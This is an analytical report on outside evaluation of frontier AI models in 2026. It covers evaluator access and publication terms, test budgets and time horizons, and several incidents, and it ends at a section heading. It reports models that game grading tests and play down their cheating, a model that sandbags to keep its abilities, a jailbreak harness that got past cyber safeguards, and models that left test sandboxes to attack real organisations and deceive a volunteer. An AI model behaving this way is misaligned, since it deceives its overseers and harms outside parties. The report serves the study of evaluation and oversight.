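Developers offered evaluators less generous terms in private negotiations than in their pledges. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Its sources, two unnamed people familiar with the talks, said both companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

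Neither company flatly denied the report. Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

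If OpenAI's contracts now reflect its answer, they improve on the approval clause of November 2025, but how much depends on what "confidential" means. The published definition covers an evaluator's own findings about an unreleased model, so a developer with the right to redact confidential information could remove nearly as much as one with the right to approve the text. Reuters also saw a contract that can prevent evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Evaluators need a short list of what a developer may remove, with findings about risk explicitly excluded.

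The companies' main worry was that embedded evaluators could take secrets to a rival. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Another would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both would probably reduce leaks but make the evaluation somewhat less effective. Employees may be less candid about a safety problem in front of a colleague, and an evaluator who sees only one company is less likely to notice a fault that several share.

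To judge a risk, an outside evaluator may need information that the company considers a trade secret. The design of a monitoring system, for example, is commercially valuable, but it also determines whether a misbehaving model could avoid detection. Rumman Chowdhury, the critic of company self-testing, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in exchange for privileged access, whether or not anyone says so.

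### What evaluators have already left out

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how such pressure can work even with a willing company. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They would have written their report from a less complete record if they had kept to the original plan.

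OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, praised the access they eventually got, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that concern about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their decisions about drafting and redaction.

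METR had made a similar admission about its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of several companies. It had offered the companies a "silent exit option", which let them leave without publicity. It was also selective about which redactions it contested. It sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

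Some of this is ordinary editorial caution, since an evaluator should leave out a claim it cannot defend. The silent exit is more troubling, because if companies with bad results were more likely to leave, those that remained would look safer than the industry as a whole, and readers could not correct for it. METR deserves credit for describing these choices, and it wants clearer standards for what future assessors can see and publish. The choices it describes also support the suspicion that evaluators soften their reports to keep their access, though any softening in these two cases was minor.

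### Anthropic's three tiers

On 14 October METR proposed conditions that address several of these problems. Under these, developers would allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and evaluators would disclose redactions and limits on their access. The next day Anthropic announced its own arrangements, and Reuters described the three tiers that Anthropic is developing.

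| Tier | What the evaluator can do | What it can publish | Evaluator named in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Carry out a narrowly defined investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| Middle | See more information | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge this | None |
| Highest | Work with access close to an employee's | Much the same as the middle tier | METR |

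Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. This may matter as much as the computer access, because an outsider often doesn't know which document to ask for.

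METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may say what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the redaction, as long as it does not reveal the information itself. Reuters describes the same three categories as off limits to METR, rather than only subject to redaction.

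For METR, these terms are far better than those in OpenAI's November 2025 excerpts. They let it publish without approval and give it the openness about redactions it had asked for. Encouraging staff to talk is close to allowing private interviews, though it doesn't guarantee that managers won't find out who said what. The ban on architecture details could matter if a model's design affected how well anyone could monitor its reasoning. Access to a company's systems also isn't the same as white-box access to its models, which an evaluator would need for some tests of hidden behaviour. Because Anthropic made the commitment voluntarily, it can presumably withdraw it.

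SecureBio's terms were much more restrictive. It was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after a pilot review of the previous report, and it needed Anthropic's approval to publish. That requirement is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's rule that developers cannot hide unfavourable findings. The contract would allow Anthropic to hide them, though it might never do so. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

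Anthropic attributes the difference to experience, saying that new evaluators must first learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company. This is a reasonable way to protect secrets, but it discourages new evaluators from being blunt, because they must satisfy the company they are evaluating before they can publish freely.

### Did SecureBio and Accenture move up?

In September Anthropic announced Faculty, which Accenture owns, as its first embedded evaluator, though the details of access and reporting were still undecided. In October it described its partnerships other than METR's as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. The terms for those other partners became less clear on 30 November, when Johnson wrote in CyberScoop that Anthropic had embedded METR, SecureBio and Accenture with "employee-like access" to its models.

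Johnson was reporting on *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a new essay in which Anthropic's chief executive writes that the company has "begun working with embedded evaluators" and links to its October announcement (Amodei, 2026). The essay doesn't establish that either organisation had moved to a higher tier. Anthropic may have moved both up a tier during those weeks, or Johnson may have applied METR's terms to all three. The October account is more specific, since it gives SecureBio's task and its publication rule. Until Anthropic or SecureBio confirms a change, it would be unwise to assume that SecureBio could have published a review without permission.

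### Can six people audit Anthropic?

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison is unfavorable to Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and a process developed over decades. Under Anthropic's arrangement, six people would have to read risk reviews, training records, incident reports and test results while also designing their own evaluations, and he expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up. He would still rather have the arrangement than not, but calls it a pilot.

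Others quoted alongside Krell were more enthusiastic. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security said that seeing how a company reached its answers gives outsiders a much better chance of finding what it overlooked. Both are probably right that access is valuable, but neither addresses Krell's point about numbers.

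A small team can find a lot if it chooses where to look. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Random sampling can also catch widespread problems. If 5% of a company's incident records were wrong, a random sample of 60 would include at least one incorrect record about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

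Sampling is much less useful for finding rare or hidden problems. If only one record in 10,000 revealed a serious incident, the same sample would have a 0.6% chance of including it. The team would then depend on a tip from an employee, which is why private interviews matter so much. Six people can show that a company has a particular fault and check specific claims, but they can't give much assurance that nothing else is wrong. Krell is right that the number of evaluators should grow with the models' abilities. Money may not be the main obstacle, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

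### What METR has published, and what OpenAI has done

Since the embedding began, METR has published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, one on 20 October about misalignment in high-stakes settings and one on 5 November about the risks of automating AI research. METR calls both reviews "external" and does not say in its announcements whether the six embedded employees wrote them.

METR had also produced reviews like these before any of its staff worked inside Anthropic. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied an unredacted copy of its report, an internal critique by its own stress-testing team, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark every conclusion that relied on private evidence, so readers could see which ones they had to take on trust.

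METR also did not need embedded staff to criticise Anthropic. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR said that, on the original report's evidence alone, it would probably have rejected the company's conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. It also told Anthropic to survey more employees about how they used its models and to offer them more detailed answer options. The two autumn reviews are therefore weak evidence of what embedding adds. Stronger evidence would be METR discovering, from inside, an incident or broken commitment that Anthropic had not intended to disclose.

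OpenAI has admitted outside evaluators for specific projects. One was the Hugging Face investigation. In another, one employee from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned behaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities, which METR announced on 22 October. OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators, which include two assessments by METR, cover more than a short test before a release. But OpenAI does not appear to have announced a standing team like METR's at Anthropic, or comparable publication terms.

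In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed both companies' efforts but argued that neither had delivered the full employee-like access it had promised. He attributed this to the cost and annoyance of protecting intellectual property, which even a well-meaning company has to do. Amodei now wants federal law to provide for embedded evaluators. The White House Accord calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how to conduct it, so each company's contracts still determine access, redactions and publication.

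## How much a test result can support

An evaluator with good access and full publication rights can still measure badly. It may stop the model too early, miss that the model cheated, or never test the situation in which the model misbehaves. Before using a score, a bank or regulator needs to know what claim the evaluator was testing and what could have distorted the result.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is a useful guide to both questions. OpenAI has a stake in how outsiders test its models, but government institutes have reached many of the same conclusions.

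### Three claims and the set-up each one needs

The playbook distinguishes claims about capability, comparison and safeguards, and recommends a different harness for each.

| Claim | Suitable set-up | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a certain task when someone tries hard to make it succeed | The strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably choose | Whether it would beat another model under equal conditions |
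| One model does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance | The most that either model can do |
| The safeguards hold against a certain kind of attacker | The strongest credible attack by that attacker, within a stated budget | Whether they would hold against someone with more skill or money |

To compare successive models fairly in its cyber tests, UK AISI gives each one 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. But when it wanted to know how much GPT-5.5 could do, it allowed 50 million tokens on individual tasks and 100 million on simulated networks. A reader who took a result from the 2.5-million-token tests as the limit of a model's ability would underestimate the danger.

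### Budgets and harnesses

UK AISI and Irregular measured the effect of budget directly by running some of their private cyber tasks on older and newer models, with limits of 50 million tokens at UK AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Both used a form of compaction, which lets a model keep track of earlier work when the full record no longer fits in its memory. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones.

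Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. UK AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings (log₂ 25), or 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the model would reach about 35% at 100 million. A regulator who had set a danger threshold at 20% would reach opposite conclusions from the tests at 2 million and 50 million tokens.

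The effect was also large on UK AISI's simulated networks. According to OpenAI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. Because the 59% is a maximum and OpenAI doesn't give the underlying scores, it can't be used to correct another model's result. The safer conclusion is that a score still rising when the test stops is a lower bound.

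Harnesses can have a similar effect. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's simulated networks with compaction than without it. If an evaluator had left compaction out, its results would have reflected the limits of its own software as well as the model's.

A longer run need not be expensive. UK AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average at the 50-million limit, and none cost more than $60. Repeating many tasks many times costs more. Irregular proposes dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes, which better indicates what an attack would cost. If one of ten $10 attempts succeeds, the cost per success is $100, which a criminal could easily afford. In a real attack, though, failed attempts might set off an alarm, and the simulated networks had no active defenders.

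These findings may not apply outside cybersecurity. UK AISI notes that METR's results suggest larger budgets may stop helping on some software engineering tasks.

Chance also affects results when tests are this long. GPT-5.5 completed UK AISI's 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best result on record was three in ten. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, and three with a rate from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence intervals). The difference is therefore very weak evidence of which model is the better attacker. OpenAI's system card also reports that GPT-5.5's lead on individual cyber tasks was within the margin of error. News accounts of its first place tended to leave this out.

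### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR uses its time horizon to compare models. To calculate it, METR has people complete a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is:

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

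Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length *t* at which the chance of success is one half, and *b* controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks lengthen. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. If *b* were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of three hours. The 80% figure is more useful to a company that can't accept failure on half its jobs.

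eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon does not measure how long a model can run continuously, which is a common misreading.

The curve needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved several of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could not put a firm upper limit on its ability. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate as about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. UK AISI has the same trouble with its cyber version of the measure. Its longest task takes a person 12 hours, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview almost always succeeded on the longest tasks.

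Even a precise time horizon can mislead someone judging the speed of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

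### When the model cheats

OpenAI's playbook gives GPT-5.4 as an example of reward hacking. METR first estimated the model's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks, and the estimate fell to about six hours once METR stopped counting those.

METR could not correct the result for GPT-5.6 Sol so easily. It counts a model as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

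| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model might have solved some of the tasks honestly |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Several of the most informative long tasks have no data left |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks | The model gets credit for work it did not do |

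The upper end of the middle estimate is more than five years of full-time work. METR was right not to treat any of these numbers as robust. A customer who saw only "11.3 hours" would not know how much the result depended on the scoring rule. The result also depends on the harness. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its ReAct harness, but METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat.

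METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion was probably correct, but it had weaker support than a successful measurement would have provided. Some of the scores came from the developer, and the long-term trend can't show whether a new model has departed from it, which is one of the things a pre-release test is meant to check.

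### What long tasks leave out

Some critics reject the time horizon even when the model has not cheated on the tests. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the time horizon shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He says METR's sample of human testers was too small and biased. He also quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work: a computer can score every task, the model never has to deal with other agents, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty.

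In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the charts with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than the charts predict. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of task that models complete with 80% success also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied.

METR has tried to close this gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), an update on public models, added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving on tasks with checkable answers but did worse on tasks that needed judgement. For instance, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff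 considered none of the designs useful.

If Witkin means that the measure is worthless, he goes too far, since Naam objects to the size of the forecasts and METR's tasks do measure something. But anyone relying on the result should ask how closely the tasks resemble their own concern. Success in hacking is often easy to check, because the attacker either gets into the system or doesn't. A long time horizon on checkable tasks therefore gives a bank's security team more reason to worry than it gives a manager reason to hand over a research department to AI.

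### Testing safeguards like an attacker

A weak test makes safeguards look better than they are. UK AISI's experts broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards with a custom harness they built using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness inserted a pattern that got past the safeguards, kept it in place over a long conversation and reused it for each malicious request. An evaluator that typed in single prompts might have missed the weakness, or found it without realising how much an attacker could do with it.

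The attack worked on every malicious cyber query in the test, which was enough to show a serious flaw. If it had failed, the result would have been weaker evidence that the safeguards worked, because OpenAI had supplied the queries.

OpenAI gave testers more help with GPT-5.6. Four private organisations attacked the safeguards for more than a month. They could read the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations and see live how OpenAI's filters classified each message. Real attackers have neither advantage, so safeguards that survive such a test deserve more confidence than ones that survive attacks from ordinary accounts. The testers found jailbreaks, and OpenAI says it dealt with all of them before launch, but a later attacker may find another.

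### When the model recognises the test

The playbook leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment. Such testing is difficult because a model that suspects someone is watching may behave well for that reason.

Apollo Research tests for sandbagging by giving a model a reason to do badly. For example, the model learns that a high score may lead the developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* found in 2025 that GPT-5 would sandbag to keep its abilities. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model Apollo tested that did not sandbag on any of these tasks. On one of them, it had an incentive to score below 50% but answered 99.6% of the questions correctly.

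But in 52% of the samples from that task, GPT-5.5 showed moderate or strong signs in its reasoning that it knew it was in an alignment test. In some, it named a "sandbagging/deception eval". In the comparison samples, which gave the model no reason to sandbag, the figure was 0%. GPT-5.5 may have no inclination to sandbag, or it may avoid sandbagging when it suspects someone is testing for it.

Even if every wrong answer came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, the error rate among those samples would be about 0.8% (0.4 ÷ 48), so the model would still have answered more than 99% of them correctly. But the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The model may therefore have noticed the test in some of these samples too, which makes Apollo's result less reassuring.

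Good behaviour on one test is also weak evidence of good behaviour on another. GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished an impossible programming task in 29% of Apollo's samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

Awareness figures are hard to compare across reports. The GPT-5.5 card puts the model's overall rate at 22.1%, but the GPT-5.6 card gives 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two GPT-5.5 figures presumably come from different checkpoints or sets of tests, so comparing Sol's 16% with the older 22.1% would badly underestimate the drop. Sol was also often wrong about what a test was for, and it completely misunderstood the purpose of one of Apollo's sandbagging tests in about 70% of samples.

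UK AISI gave Sol machine-learning tasks with instructions to aim for impossibly good scores. In its reports to the user, Sol often played down its cheating or left it out, although it described its actions as cheating in its reasoning. Someone who read only the reports would have missed much of the cheating.

METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had noticed the cheating and concealment and told METR about them, which suggests it would also notice something worse. Later models may learn to evade monitoring, so METR says it could become more concerned if one showed far fewer such problems. That position is reasonable, but it makes results harder for a relying party to interpret, because a cleaner result may mean either a better model or a less informative test.

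### What Anthropic's tests missed

In September 2026, after incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during misconfigured cyber tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its own pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic had better access to the models than almost any outsider gets, so more access alone would not have been enough.

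Anthropic's system cards had already described milder versions of the behaviour, including models that interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue or pursued a task recklessly. The audits did not show how far a model would go. Anthropic had never tried a cyber exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted targets.

The analysis also showed that a model's own account is weak evidence. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic largely accepted this explanation and called the incidents closer to operational failures. It later reran the model from different points in the transcript with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to admit that it might cause harm, but barely changed what it did. The model stopped only when the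 evidence was unambiguous. Other copies, shown the same computer output without the earlier conversation, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

Evaluators usually worry that a model will behave well because it thinks it is in a test. Mythos 5 cited the same belief as a reason to keep attacking. Its reasoning also misled one kind of monitor that Anthropic later tried on the transcript, though the company's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour.

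Anthropic has since added tests for these behaviours to its pre-release work, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. For its investigation, it also built tasks that a model can't finish without probing or breaking its sandbox, and a scenario based partly on the Hugging Face attack. In the replicated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved in these ways about 30% of the time.

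The lower rate is an improvement, but 30% is still high for conduct of this kind. It is also hard to interpret, because the newer models acted harmfully only after saying that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. The new tests should catch a repeat of the summer's failures, but Anthropic expects that other gaps remain.

### What reporting standards require

Several groups have listed what a report should include. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is the most specific checklist and was written with help from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. NIST's AI 800-2 is broader, and the International Network bases much of its guidance on it.

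| Document | What it covers | What it asks for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Reports of chemical and biological benchmarks | Model version, active safeguards, elicitation, number of runs, human baselines, and results that would rule a danger in or out | Grades the report, not the test |
| NIST AI 800-2, as the International Network describes it | Automated evaluations, including issues specific to agents | Comparable results, realistic conditions and controlled costs | The Network adds advice for third-party evaluators, especially on elicitation |
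| International Network's guidance | Automated tests, mostly of capability | Separate data for tuning and final scoring, full logs, checks for cheating and awareness | Leaves out safeguard tests, tests of a model's tendencies and the interpretation of results |
| OpenAI's playbook | Tests of capability, comparison and safeguards | The claim, harness, budget and validity checks | Leaves misalignment tests unresolved |

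Strong elicitation can inflate a test result. If an evaluator keeps adjusting its prompts until the model does well on a set of questions, the score will overstate how well the model does on new ones. The International Network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping the rest for the final score. It also advises evaluators to compare early results with published ones, in case a faulty set-up is giving them a degraded version of the model.

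STREAM's most valuable requirement is probably that a report state which results would change its conclusion and whether the evaluator wrote these down in advance. METR asked OpenAI for something similar during the gpt-oss review and got only part of it. Without such a statement, a company can decide what counts as dangerous after seeing the score.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends including a confidence interval in almost every evaluation. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. ISED also wants evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. For example, METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and cautioned readers not to treat the evaluation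 as robust formal oversight.

A report can meet every item on these lists and still describe a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM covers only reporting quality. But a reader who knows the harness, budget and uncertainty can at least see how a test was weak, and another evaluator can try to run a better one.

### Does the playbook favour OpenAI?

Some of OpenAI's advice works against its own interests. Stronger elicitation tends to raise dangerous-capability scores, which may force a company to add safeguards or delay a release. The playbook also cites the successful attack on GPT-5.5 as an example of good testing, which a company concerned only with publicity would have left out.

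OpenAI asks evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, which makes sense because customers use it. Its suggestion to use Codex CLI, the command-line version, as a shared harness for comparing models from different companies deserves more caution. Anyone can check the open-source code for obvious bias, but OpenAI's models may still have an advantage in software their developer built. Anthropic ran into the reverse problem in 2025, when GPT-4o and o3 made tool errors in a harness designed for Claude.

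The advice on budgets also leaves room for self-interest. OpenAI correctly warns that a safeguard test with too large a budget can exaggerate a problem. But someone has to decide how much time and money a realistic attacker has, and a company that dislikes a result can always say that the tester's budget was unrealistically large. Similarly, removing reward hacking from a capability score is sound practice, but it also lowers the score, which the developer may prefer.

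The playbook doesn't cover who pays the evaluator or who approves the report, and its list of details to publish is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". A regulator could adopt most of that list unchanged, but it should set the attacker's budget itself and require at least one comparison in a harness that none of the tested companies built.

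## How outside cyber testing was suspended and restarted in 2026

Cyber tests that measure the most a model can do are risky because the model works for many hours with its filters off. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta took unauthorised action against real organisations during tests. Several of the companies and institutes involved then paused some of their testing while they looked for the cause.

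### From Hugging Face to Anthropic's halt

One of OpenAI's internal monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. The next day OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it disclosed this on 21 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI immediately paused research-cluster runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to execute code and then reviewed the remaining work case by case, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

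OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check whether Claude had done anything similar. On Thursday 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found suspicious transcripts the same day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By Friday it had identified three incidents involving six runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

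All three began in a test environment built by Irregular, the company that had tested GPT-5's hacking ability. In each run, Claude was attempting a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. The models ran without the public versions' filters but still had their usual safety training.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs.

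| Model | Runs | Effect on real organisations | How the model responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took login details, reached a database of live customer or company data, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's systems | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
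| Internal research model | 1 | Entered the systems of an organisation unconnected with the test | Eventually stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |

When Anthropic reran the research model from points in the transcript, the model continued the attack most of the time, which makes its original decision to stop less reassuring.

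The first review missed the January incident because the AI agent Anthropic used to search for relevant transcripts overlooked a set of them. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while gathering material for METR, so preparing for an outside review had already been useful. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an initial filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The wider search makes another large omission less likely, but Anthropic ran it and used its own model for most of the reading.

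### Why the internet connection was open

Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The machines did have access, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company's account explains what each had expected the other to do. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden information, so Claude had no instruction to leave a real company alone if it came across one.

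The false statement made it easier for Claude to treat real systems as part of the exercise, but Anthropic found in its September analysis that the statement doesn't excuse everything that followed.

Several ordinary checks could have caught the open connection. Nobody verified every route to the internet before the tests began or monitored these runs live. Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. It had spent the spring strengthening its security, but admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

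Irregular published its own explanation, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, in mid-August. It concentrates on a scenario in which a malicious employee tries to reach a company's sensitive data. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company and checked it, but missed a little-known real domain with the same name. The instructions gave the simulated target's internal addresses, and in nearly all runs the model stayed there. In a few, it targeted the real domain instead, which had poor security.

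Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic first counted incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, though that total may include tests Irregular did not run. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, an evaluator who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one case.

Tight deadlines made the problem worse. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations for each engagement and reports within 48 to 72 hours. The Claude runs in question lasted about 10 to 34 hours each, which left little time to study the logs before the results were due. Monitoring software was also of limited help, because it flagged most of the legitimate attacks the models were supposed to attempt.

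Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, while Anthropic says each of its first three incidents came from a different one. The coincidence of names explains the attack by Opus 4.7 but not the malicious software that Mythos 5 published, so a better check on invented names would have prevented only some of the harm. Closing the open connection would have prevented all of the harm, because every incident involved it.

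### Who was told, and when

Anthropic notified Irregular on Monday 27 July and tried to contact the three affected organisations the same day. It reached two, and neither had noticed the intrusion. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from its tests and broken into a real website, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed the following week. Anthropic informed the public on 30 July. Irregular told Axios that day that its own investigation was continuing (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

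Anthropic published quickly, within a week of finding the incidents. Its weekend delay in telling Irregular is harder to defend, because Irregular also tested other companies' models. If Anthropic had called earlier, even without all the details, Irregular might have been able to check the connection and warn those companies sooner.

Meta also disclosed an incident involving Irregular. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May, according to a news report quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a log of such cases. Google said Gemini ended each intrusion after finding that the systems belonged to a real company.

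Irregular had written in August that it waited to publish its explanation until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly. Google's confirmation came later, so either Irregular did not count the Gemini intrusions as part of the same problem, or it published before the public knew about all the customers involved. Either way, readers of the August account would have underestimated how many developers were affected.

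### The British incident

UK AISI had its own incident the same week, but it had connected the models to the internet on purpose so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. The test compared two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs.

On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. The unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. The team found it through general security monitoring because nobody was watching the test as it ran.

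AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 therefore acted outside its limits in about 21% of its 43 runs, and Sol in about 3% of its 35.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to deceive the volunteer maintainer of a public software project into approving malicious code. The volunteer refused. One agent also left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not fully independent. The 21% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model would behave this way in a fresh test. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several attempts had failed only because people were careful.

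The institute attributed the behaviour partly to misconfigured prompts, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the task within the permitted limits. But the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and some systems they could not, but did not explain what they could do on the open internet. UK AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier, weaker models and admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider.

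UK AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and published its account the next day. It promised tighter network controls and live monitoring, and said staff would in future have to justify giving a model internet access.

### What stopped and what continued
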